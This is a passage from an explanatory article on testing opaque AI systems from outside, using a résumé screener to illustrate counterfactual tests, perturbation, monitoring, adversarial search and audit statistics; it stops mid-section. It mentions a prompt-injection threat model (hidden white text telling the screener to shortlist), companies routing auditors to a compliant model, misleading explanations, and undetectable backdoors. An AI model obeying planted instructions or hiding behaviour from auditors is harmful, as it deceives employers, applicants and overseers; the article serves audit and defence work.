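# Testing opaque AI systems from the outside: counterfactual, perturbation, distribution-shift and continuous adversarial methods in audits

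## What it means to audit a system from the outside

An AI audit systematically tests an AI system against a stated claim, rule or standard and documents the finding. Regulators, companies, academics and journalists audit systems that score loan applications, rank search results, screen job candidates and answer medical questions. Auditors from outside the company usually cannot see how such a system reaches a decision, but they can send it inputs, watch its outputs and sometimes study records of its use. Four methods work within these limits. An auditor can change one fact in an input and compare the decisions (counterfactual testing), make changes that should not matter (perturbation analysis), watch for change over time (distribution-shift monitoring), or keep searching for inputs that make the system fail (continuous adversarial testing).

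The running example is a résumé screener, software that an employer buys to read each application and either shortlist or reject the applicant. An auditor can submit as many invented résumés as the budget allows and see every decision, but never the code or the model behind it. The auditee, meaning the company or body whose system the auditor tests, could be the employer, the software vendor, or both. In a real dispute of this kind, Workday, which sells human-resources software, must face claims that its AI tools weeded out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

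### Audits and access

A test produces observations, but in an audit someone must also judge whether those observations are enough to support the conclusion. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, and say that every robustness claim should name the system, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. For example, "the hiring screener is fair" is too vague to check, but an auditor can check whether version 3 of the screener shortlists men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other among this year's applicants for warehouse jobs at this employer.

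Definitions of an audit differ on whether the auditor must be independent and how much access the work requires. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes independence part of the definition. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also counts internal auditors, along with external auditors hired by the auditee and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes audits as a way of understanding a system "without direct access to the internals" (quoted in Scheffler, *Opening AI's black box*, 2026). For the most capable models, however, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for work based on deep access to non-public information. By that standard, a test of a leading chatbot conducted entirely from the outside is an assessment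 rather than an audit.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal computations. Grey-box access lies between the two, but definitions differ. Brundage and colleagues include such things as a model's written-out reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for logs and prompts without the weights. Brundage and colleagues put logs, training data and documentation in a separate category, outside-the-box access, which an auditor can have with or without access to the model itself. If the employer hands over the screener's past decisions, they belong in this category.

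Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They consider black-box access the minimum an auditor should have. Neither the training data nor a description of the training procedure can replace it, because either can yield many models that behave differently. Only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system that applicants will face. Queries also let the auditor try cases that have not yet arisen and rerun the same test after the vendor replaces the model. All this assumes that the auditee gives the auditor and the applicants the same system, which Cen and Alur list among the open problems. Researchers also disagree about whether queries alone are enough for a rigorous audit, as the next section discusses.

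### Why the system is closed

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning. The first and last matter most to a professional auditor.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. The screener's model is the vendor's product, and a rival with the weights could copy it. The employer's records contain personal data about applicants, and wider access brings security risks. Laws that call for audits or risk assessments also limit what an auditor can demand. Cen and Alur (2024) note that California's privacy act does not require a business to disclose trade secrets in its risk assessments, and that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits to protect confidential information. Some auditors, especially journalists,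 test without telling the auditee, so they have only the access any user has. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the typical access for each type of auditor: white-box for a company's own teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and civil society.

For now, an auditor who holds a neural network's weights still needs to test its behaviour. If the screener were a list of rules ("reject anyone with a gap of more than twelve months"), an auditor with the code could read it. A neural network contains no such list. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and no single weight stands for "prefers this kind of name". The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded, as Computer Weekly reported, that even developers often find it difficult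 to predict how general-purpose models will behave, and why. Interpretability research, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as looking at the wiring inside a model instead of testing what it does, is an attempt to change this.

### The four methods

Each method holds something still so that a change in the output has a limited number of explanations.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What the auditor measures | Question about the screener |
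|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | One chosen fact, such as the applicant's name | The rest of the résumé, the job, the system's version and settings | Difference in decisions or scores between the two versions | Does this fact change the outcome? |
| Perturbation test | Details such as typos, layout or phrasing, or a qualification that should count | The other content, the job, the system's version and settings | Share of decisions that flip, or size of the change in score | Does the screener respond to what should matter, and only to that? |
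| Distribution-shift monitoring | Time, and with it the applicants, the jobs and perhaps the system | The reference period and the statistics the auditor computes | Distance between current and earlier inputs, outputs or error rates | Do earlier findings still apply? |
| Continuous adversarial testing | Inputs, each chosen in the light of earlier outputs | The definition of failure and the permitted number of tries | Failures found, and the share of attempts that succeed | Can someone make the screener fail, and how easily? |

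Counterfactual and perturbation tests look alike in practice because both compare an input with an edited copy, but they serve different purposes. A counterfactual test checks whether the output depends on a fact that is important in its own right, often because the law protects it, while a perturbation test measures how sensitive the system is to changes in general.

Monitoring differs from the other methods because the auditor may change nothing. It needs either records of real decisions or a fixed set of queries to resend at intervals. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that monitoring is necessary because tests before release cannot fully predict how users and data will change afterwards.

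Adversarial testing needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. For the screener, a natural threat model is that an applicant can edit only his own résumé but might hide a line of white text in it instructing the model to shortlist him.

Each row of the table needs its own evidence because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to others. For example, a screener that ignores names may still reject good applicants because their résumés use two columns.

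### Sampling error, false alarms and missed effects

Suppose the auditor sends the screener 400 résumés under names common among white Americans, and 400 comparable résumés under names common among Black Americans. The screener shortlists 30% of the first batch and 26% of the second. The names may explain the four-point gap. So may sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which résumés happened to land in which batch. (Some systems add randomness of their own, giving different answers to the same input.) The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which for this gap is

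√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 400) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a ten-point gap to a two-point gap in the opposite direction.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption, the null hypothesis, that the screener complies, and gives it up only if the evidence is strong enough. Two probabilities describe how well this works:

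false-positive rate = P(the auditor reports a violation, given that the system complies)

power = P(the auditor reports a violation, given that the system does not comply)

Auditors often set the false-positive rate at 5%, which here means reporting only gaps of more than about six points. Power then depends on the size of the true gap. This audit would detect a true gap of four points only about one time in four. Power reaches 80%, a common target, when the true gap is about nine points. This is the audit's detection floor, the smallest effect it could reliably have found. Four times as many résumés would halve the floor, and lowering it to one point would take more than 30,000 résumés per group. Sending each résumé under both names usually requires far fewer résumés, because differences between them then cancel out.

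"No significant difference" is weak evidence of fairness when an audit can detect only large differences. Cen and Alur find this confusion in New York City's rules for yearly bias audits of hiring software, which call for enough data to be "statistically significant". Significance applies only to rejecting the null hypothesis, so if the null is that the screener complies, no amount of data can significantly confirm that it does. Presuming compliance also puts the burden of proof on whoever challenges the employer, which gives the employer a reason to release as little data as possible. Cen and Alur point out that presuming noncompliance instead would give the employer a reason to release more.

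*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) argues that a null result means nothing unless the audit establishes the smallest effect it could detect. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, signalling race and gender only through names. They checked their null results in several ways, including a planted control, which is a known disparity inserted to see whether the test finds it. In the triage rankings, the test measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. It measured a planted 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so the method could not distinguish an effect of that size from zero. They also ran a placebo arm, in which all the names came from one demographic group and were divided arbitrarily for comparison, so any difference found was a false alarm.

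Vohra and Ravikiran's strongest check was an equivalence test, which in effect applies the reversed presumption. They fixed a margin in advance of 0.067 positions in a ranking, the largest penalty an earlier study had reported on that outcome, and tested whether the data could rule out a penalty that large. The hiring data could, with an upper bound of 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the detection floors were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the test could neither detect nor exclude a penalty at the margin. All three domains had produced the same "no significant effect", but it was evidence that a ranking penalty of the published size was absent only in hiring.

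The last complication is that auditors rarely ask one question. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: three domains, four groups and three ways of putting the question. If there were no real effect anywhere, and the 36 tests were independent with a false-positive rate of 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84.

An auditor who reported only the most striking of the 36 results would therefore wrongly find bias in an unbiased system about five times out of six. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 36 and requires each test to have a p-value below about 0.0014. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null is true. This correction makes false alarms rare but raises the detection floor. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest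 to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/36, and reports the first k results. This limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%. None of their 36 comparisons passed. Cen and Alur observe that the problem is harder when the same system is audited repeatedly, because nobody may know beforehand how many tests there will be.

### Three claims an audit might support

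Most of these statistics concern one kind of claim, about an average rate on a stated population. In Cen and Alur's notation, f(x) is 1 if the screener shortlists applicant x and 0 if not, and the screener passes a group-fairness requirement if

|E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 2]| ≤ η,

where E is an average over some distribution of applicants and η is the tolerance. Changing the distribution can change the answer. A screener with equal shortlisting rates among warehouse applicants may have unequal ones among accountants. The claim also needs a version and a date, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

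A claim that a failure exists is much easier to establish. To show that the screener sometimes rejects a person because of a name, the auditor needs one résumé for which changing the name changes the decision, and does so again when the test is repeated. The search for that résumé can be as biased as the auditor likes, because one repeatable case is enough. But a case found this way doesn't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary use.

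The third kind of claim is that no failure exists. Cen and Alur write such requirements as a maximum,

max ℓ(f(x), x) ≤ η for x in S,

where ℓ measures the harm of an output and S is the set of inputs that the claim covers. One counterexample refutes it. To prove it by queries alone, the auditor would have to try every member of S, which is possible for a form with a dozen tick-boxes and hopeless for résumés. The worst failure that an evaluator has found is, as Brundage and colleagues put it, only a lower bound on the worst that the system could do.

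A test that finds no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the auditor draws 3,000 résumés at random from the applicant pool and none produces a failure, then the failure rate in that pool is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An employer with 200,000 applications a year could still have nearly 200 failures. The limit holds only for random draws from the same pool, so it does not cover applicants who deliberately search for a phrase that gets them shortlisted.

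## What queries alone can and cannot prove

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives, and that an auditor draws n of those inputs independently and at random. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

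The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless the sample is small. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact form for small trials of new treatments and also uses it in reverse to plan the size of a trial. An auditor who wants to show that a failure rate is below p₀ needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) queries with no failures.

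After 3,000 queries with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, so a chatbot with ten million uses a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. Lowering that bound to ten failures a day would take about three million queries with no failures. The true rate may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% bound in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. They prefer to use the whole range of plausible rates, together with anything else the analyst knows.

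The bound also depends on how the auditor collected and graded the sample. Putting 30 names into each of 100 résumés yields 3,000 queries but far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a résumé that causes no failure under one name will probably cause none under most others. A sample of English queries with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in Bengali. If the auditor's grading misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. A single failure among the 3,000 queries raises the 0.1% bound to about 0.16%.

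### Testing by betting

An auditor who follows the résumé screener for a year will want to look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test raises the risk of a false alarm. If the screener treats two groups identically and the auditor tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points in the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and it keeps rising as looks are added. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves a similar result for automated workflows that release an output as soon as a running p-value falls below a threshold.

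An anytime-valid test keeps its false-positive rate however often the auditor looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one for fairness audits around an imaginary gambler who bets that the system favours one group:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, the gambler picks a stake λ between −1 and 1, using only past results. A positive stake is a bet on group A, and a negative one is a bet on group B.
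3. The auditor observes the decisions on one applicant from each group, scoring 1 for shortlisted and 0 for rejected, and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(A − B).
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen false-positive rate, the auditor reports a disparity. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Otherwise the betting continues.

With a constant stake of 0.4, the first seven pairs might go like this:

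| Pair | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected | Rejected | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | Rejected | Shortlisted | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Shortlisted | Shortlisted | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| 6 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 7 | Shortlisted | Rejected | 1.4 | 2.30 |

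A wealth of 2.30 is weak evidence. The wealth would pass 20 if twelve pairs favoured A and two favoured B, since 1.4¹² × 0.6² ≈ 20.4.

If the screener shortlists both groups at the same rate, A − B averages zero. The multiplier then averages 1 whatever the stake, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality applies to games like this, where wealth starts at 1 and can never be negative, and it limits the probability of ever reaching 1/α to at most α. The limit covers the whole game, so the auditor may check after each pair and stop for any reason. This answers Cen and Alur's worry about repeated audits when nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

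The stake affects the speed of the test but not its validity. If the true shortlisting rates are 30% and 26%, a constant stake of 0.4 is too large, and the wealth tends to shrink even though the bet is on the right group. A stake of about 0.1 works best, and the wealth then takes around 1,500 pairs on average to reach 20. Since the auditor cannot know the best stake beforehand, Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each pair based on the differences so far. They prove that the expected number of pairs grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the true gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs to detect.

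Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with a standard permutation test, which judges a gap by reshuffling the group labels, on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch of data without correction produced far too many false positives. Using a stricter threshold for each successive batch controlled them while the data were stable, but slowed detection. The betting method kept false positives to the chosen rate and usually detected the unfair models sooner. It can also tolerate a difference of up to ε between groups. The gambler then plays two games, one for each direction of the difference, with ε subtracted from the difference in each, and the betting threshold rises from 20 to 40.

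Like a non-significant result, low wealth does not show that the screener is fair. To support a favourable claim, the auditor has to bet against non-compliance. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 0.1%. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999 after every clean query, and loses everything at the first failure, reaches 20 after 2,995 clean queries, the same number as in the zero-failure bound. If the auditor stakes less on each query, an occasional failure does not wipe out the wealth.

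*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a certificate of this kind for the claim that an AI agent completes more than 80% of its tasks. In a simulation of 8,000 sequences with a true rate of exactly 80%, 4.71% wrongly earned the certificate at the worst of six stakes, within the intended 5% limit. But the certificate is permanent. In another simulation, a process earned it at the 14th task, then failed 340 times in a row and still held it. This is mathematically correct because the guarantee concerns whether the wealth ever crosses the threshold. Anyone relying on such a certificate therefore needs to know when the system earned it.

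Other researchers have extended the approach to evaluations of language models in which each judgement costs money (*CELEUS*, 2026) and to several streams of data at once (*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, 2026).

### Systems that give the same answers

An auditor who sees only answers must reach the same verdict on any two systems that give the same answers to the same queries. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with an example, adapted here. A résumé screener rejects everyone in group A, and group B consists of 1,000 equally common résumés. The auditor, who chooses each query by a fixed rule, sends 500 of group B's résumés and gets 500 rejections. The screener may reject everyone, which would make the gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates zero. It may also reject only those 500 from group B and shortlist the other 500, which would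 make the gap 50 points. Any single estimate of the gap is therefore wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two cases.

Random queries prevent this, because a company cannot build a model around résumés it cannot predict. About 24 random résumés from group B are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points with 90% probability. But randomness does not help if the company replaces the model after the audit. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model of the known type that is consistent with the answers already given. In the example, a manipulation-proof audit takes about 500 queries instead of 24, because the company can change its decision on every résumé the auditor did not send.

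An auditee that can tell auditors from users can route the auditor's queries to a compliant model and everyone else's to another, even during the audit. More queries will not expose this, because they all go to the compliant model. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in much the same way. An auditor can respond by making queries look like ordinary use, or by checking the answers against records of real decisions.

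In a related deception, a company leaves its decisions unchanged but gives false reasons for them. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. The company makes a discriminatory decision, then builds a second model that uses only legitimate features and gives the same decision for that person, and explains the second model instead. Such a model always exists, so a single explanation can never expose the lie.

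Comparing the results of several queries can reveal discrimination. If two people are identical in every legitimate respect but get different decisions, something else must have caused the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that every discriminatory classifier has at least one such pair. Trying every possible input would therefore find one, but in practice there are far too many inputs to try.

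Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare these pairs can be by training 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 credit customers. Swapping in another customer's employment, sex and personal status, age and foreigner status changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and personal status changed 0.27%. They say an auditor would need to test 160 and 2,555 pairs respectively to be 99% confident of finding a changed decision. By the zero-failure formula, however, those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and about 107 and 1,700 pairs are enough for 99%. They add that a company might notice artificial profiles or block users who send too many queries.

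### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change a model's decision by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by queries.

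One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, and cryptographers generally assume that they exist. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem guarantees that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original model and the backdoored model differ.

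Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an auditor with the full weights and the training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor in a model trained with one learning method, random Fourier features. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.

These theorems concern sabotage by whoever trains the model. They are not evidence that such backdoors are common, or that accidental flaws are equally well hidden. They also don't undermine estimates of average rates, because inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary use or routine testing would reveal them. But a model from an untrusted developer may contain a failure that auditors could not find with any feasible number of queries.

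### Fairness audits with fewer queries

Estimating a gap between groups to within ε takes about 1/ε² random queries, whatever the system. Yan and Zhang show that an auditor who knows the type of model and the distribution of applicants can sometimes use far fewer. The auditor tracks all models of that type consistent with the answers so far, and picks each new query to narrow the range of gaps among them. Once the largest and smallest possible gaps are within 2ε of each other, the midpoint is within ε of the true gap, and the auditor can stop without knowing which remaining model is the real one. The estimate is manipulation-proof because it holds for every remaining model.

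Finding the best next query is computationally intractable in general, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster randomised method that needs somewhat more queries. Their most precise result is for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If there are d features and each group's applicants follow a normal distribution, the audit needs about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. The auditor changes one feature at a time and uses binary search to find the value at which the decision flips. For a precision of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), random sampling takes on the order of 10,000 queries, while binary search on a model with 20 features takes about 1,000.

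The saving depends on the model being simple. For model classes flexible enough to fit very many arbitrary patterns, such as large neural networks, Yan and Zhang prove that random sampling is close to the best possible in the worst case. An auditor who wrongly assumed the screener was linear would get a precise answer about a different model from the one the employer uses.

Later work chooses the queries in other ways. Yan and Zhang's practical methods first approximate the model and then calculate the gap, whereas *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) avoids approximating the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) looks for the largest disparity among several groups instead of comparing only two.

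### Certifying a smoothed model

It might seem that queries could never show that a system is stable around an input, since there are endlessly many small changes to try. Randomised smoothing achieves this by changing the system. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an input x, g adds random noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

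g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c).

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If f returns the most common class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16.

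The theorem requires no knowledge of how f works. Moving x a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Even if f gave the worst possible answers where they do not overlap, the majority answer would not change within the radius. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image, a distance of 1 could mean changing one pixel from black to white, or 100 pixels by a tenth as much.

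The auditor estimates p_A by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure formula written for the success rate instead of the failure rate. Certifying a larger radius therefore takes many more copies. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 3.8σ, and a million certify only about 4.3σ.

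Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At a radius of 0.5, their best smoothed classifier was correct and certifiably stable on 49% of test images, and correct on 67% regardless of stability. At a radius of 3, the certified share fell to 12%, even with a noise level chosen for that radius.

The certificate covers only the smoothed model g, so it applies to the decisions that applicants receive only if the employer replaces f with g. Screeners that read text are harder to smooth, because Gaussian noise makes sense for pixel values but not directly for words. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar kind of smoothing as a defence against backdoors that does not require detecting them. It works if the backdoor relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but a developer who knows the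 noise level can design the backdoor to need larger changes.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that thorough audits need white-box and outside-the-box access in addition to black-box access. Part of their case rests on logic, and the rest on a judgement about what current tools can do.

A finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues state this without a proof, but it follows from the indistinguishability argument. For any input the auditor has not tried, some other system would have given the same answers so far but fails on that input. Statistical bounds avoid this problem by assuming that future inputs come from the sampled distribution, and smoothing does so by building the necessary regularity into the system.

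By definition, black-box access also does not let an auditor test a system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.

Only testing can show how many more flaws an auditor would find with the extra access. Casper and colleagues note that the weights let an auditor calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move the output. Gradients make the search for failures much more effective on image classifiers. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They also note that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then transferred them. This supports the value of white-box methods, but it also means that auditors could benefit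 from them without the target's weights.

Several other steps in the argument rest on experience with particular tools and could change as methods improve. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box explanations are often misleading, and that further training on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had tried to remove. They also argue that query results give developers little help in fixing the cause of a failure.

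Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that understanding a model's internal workings can provide evidence that a failure does not exist. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Sample conversations can show that it does, but they are weak evidence that it never will. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's internal representations whether the user was conservative or liberal, though the classifiers might have missed the information. Casper and colleagues accept that thorough analysis of large models remains an open challenge, and the theorem on random Fourier features shows that even complete access to the weights does not always help.

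"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" reaches milder conclusions than its title suggests. It asks auditors to disclose their access and methods, and concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. Trials with planted flaws have begun to measure that difference. Queries are insufficient to show that a large model has no hidden failures, but random queries can rigorously support a claim about an average rate, as long as the auditor and the public get the same system.

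## Counterfactual tests: changing one fact and comparing decisions

In a counterfactual test, the résumé screener might shortlist Greg Baker and reject Jamal Jones on résumés that are identical except for the name. Since their qualifications are the same, either the name or random variation in the screener's answers could explain the difference. Economists developed the method to test human employers, and most of the rules for using it on AI systems come from their work.

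### From employers to language models

Employment records alone cannot show how much discrimination contributes to racial gaps in pay and jobs, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. Some researchers therefore sent matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, objected that no two actors are alike, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may let it affect their behavior. Instead, in 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned distinctively African American names to one of each and distinctively white names to the other two. This design is called a correspondence audit.

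Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African American names. The 3.2-point gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points under a white name, but by only 0.5 points under an African American name, which was not distinguishable from zero. An audit that used only the weaker résumés would therefore have found a smaller gap.

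An auditor can learn little about any one employer from four résumés. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, with up to four Black–white pairs for each job. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. The gap varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Men and women heard back equally often on average because the companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

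Testing a language model is cheaper than running a field experiment, and an auditor can submit exactly the same résumé under two names if the model keeps no memory between queries. An employer would notice the duplicate, so field experimenters send different résumés and rely on random assignment to balance the differences. If Y(A) is the decision on a résumé under name A and Y(B) the decision under name B, the auditor wants the average of Y(A) − Y(B). A test of a model can observe both decisions for each résumé, while a field experiment observes only one for each application.

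### Choosing a signal and building the pairs

An auditor can change only the signals of an invented applicant's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were much more common among African Americans than whites, or the reverse, on Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records but not recognised as such by many people. They preferred names to membership of a minority organisation because membership may signal more than race.

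Names also signal more than race. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) had 4,026 people rate 600 names. The raters expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and income than people with White names, and were about 20 points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. A gap in decisions between names could therefore partly reflect perceived class or nationality. Some evidence from human employers goes against this. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it, and Kline and colleagues could not detect any difference between names of the same race and sex.

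Neither check carries over automatically to a language model. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that perceptions of socioeconomic status varied with the race their names signalled, and they treat any gap as a response to everything the name conveys. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also notes that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". For many audits this is acceptable, since real applicants' names carry the same associations. But the audit report should say that the screener responds to distinctively Black names, without claiming to know what it infers from them.

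An auditor who changes one fact in a résumé must keep the rest fixed, or they cannot tell which change affected the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. But besides using different names, titles and pronouns, the versions also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic".

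To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and tested all four combinations of male or female name line and male-coded or female-coded wording. The two effects add up to the original gap. For Llama, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, they were

1.33% (name line) + 2.34% (wording) = 3.67%.

The wording raised GPT-4o-mini's estimate by 1.03%, while the male name line had no detectable effect (−0.41%, with an interval that included zero). Without the second experiment, an auditor might have reported that the model estimated higher salaries for men because of their names.

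In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar risk when auditors use a language model to write the résumés, because the model may change how qualified an applicant seems while it inserts the signal. They write a neutral résumé first and add the signal in a separate step. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style. Auditors can then use a simple program, as Keita and colleagues did, to confirm that the two versions differ only in the signal.

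Drawing names at random from a long list, separately for each pair, prevents one unusual name from skewing the result. An auditor who sends both versions of every résumé does not need to randomise which résumé gets which name. If the screener compares applicants side by side, the auditor must randomise their order.

The last preparation is to send some identical queries twice, to measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Comparing this variation with the differences between groups needs care when there are more than two groups. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues, who tested names from six groups, divided the range of the six scores by the difference between two runs of the same query. They got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random draws are, on average, further apart than two draws are. With normally distributed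 noise and no disparity, the expected ratio is 2.25.

### McNemar's test on 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and built four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers drew both names at random from the lists used in the two field experiments. In each query, they told the model that it was a hiring manager, gave it one advertisement and one applicant, and asked for a single word, "yes" or "no", on whether to advance the applicant to a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero.

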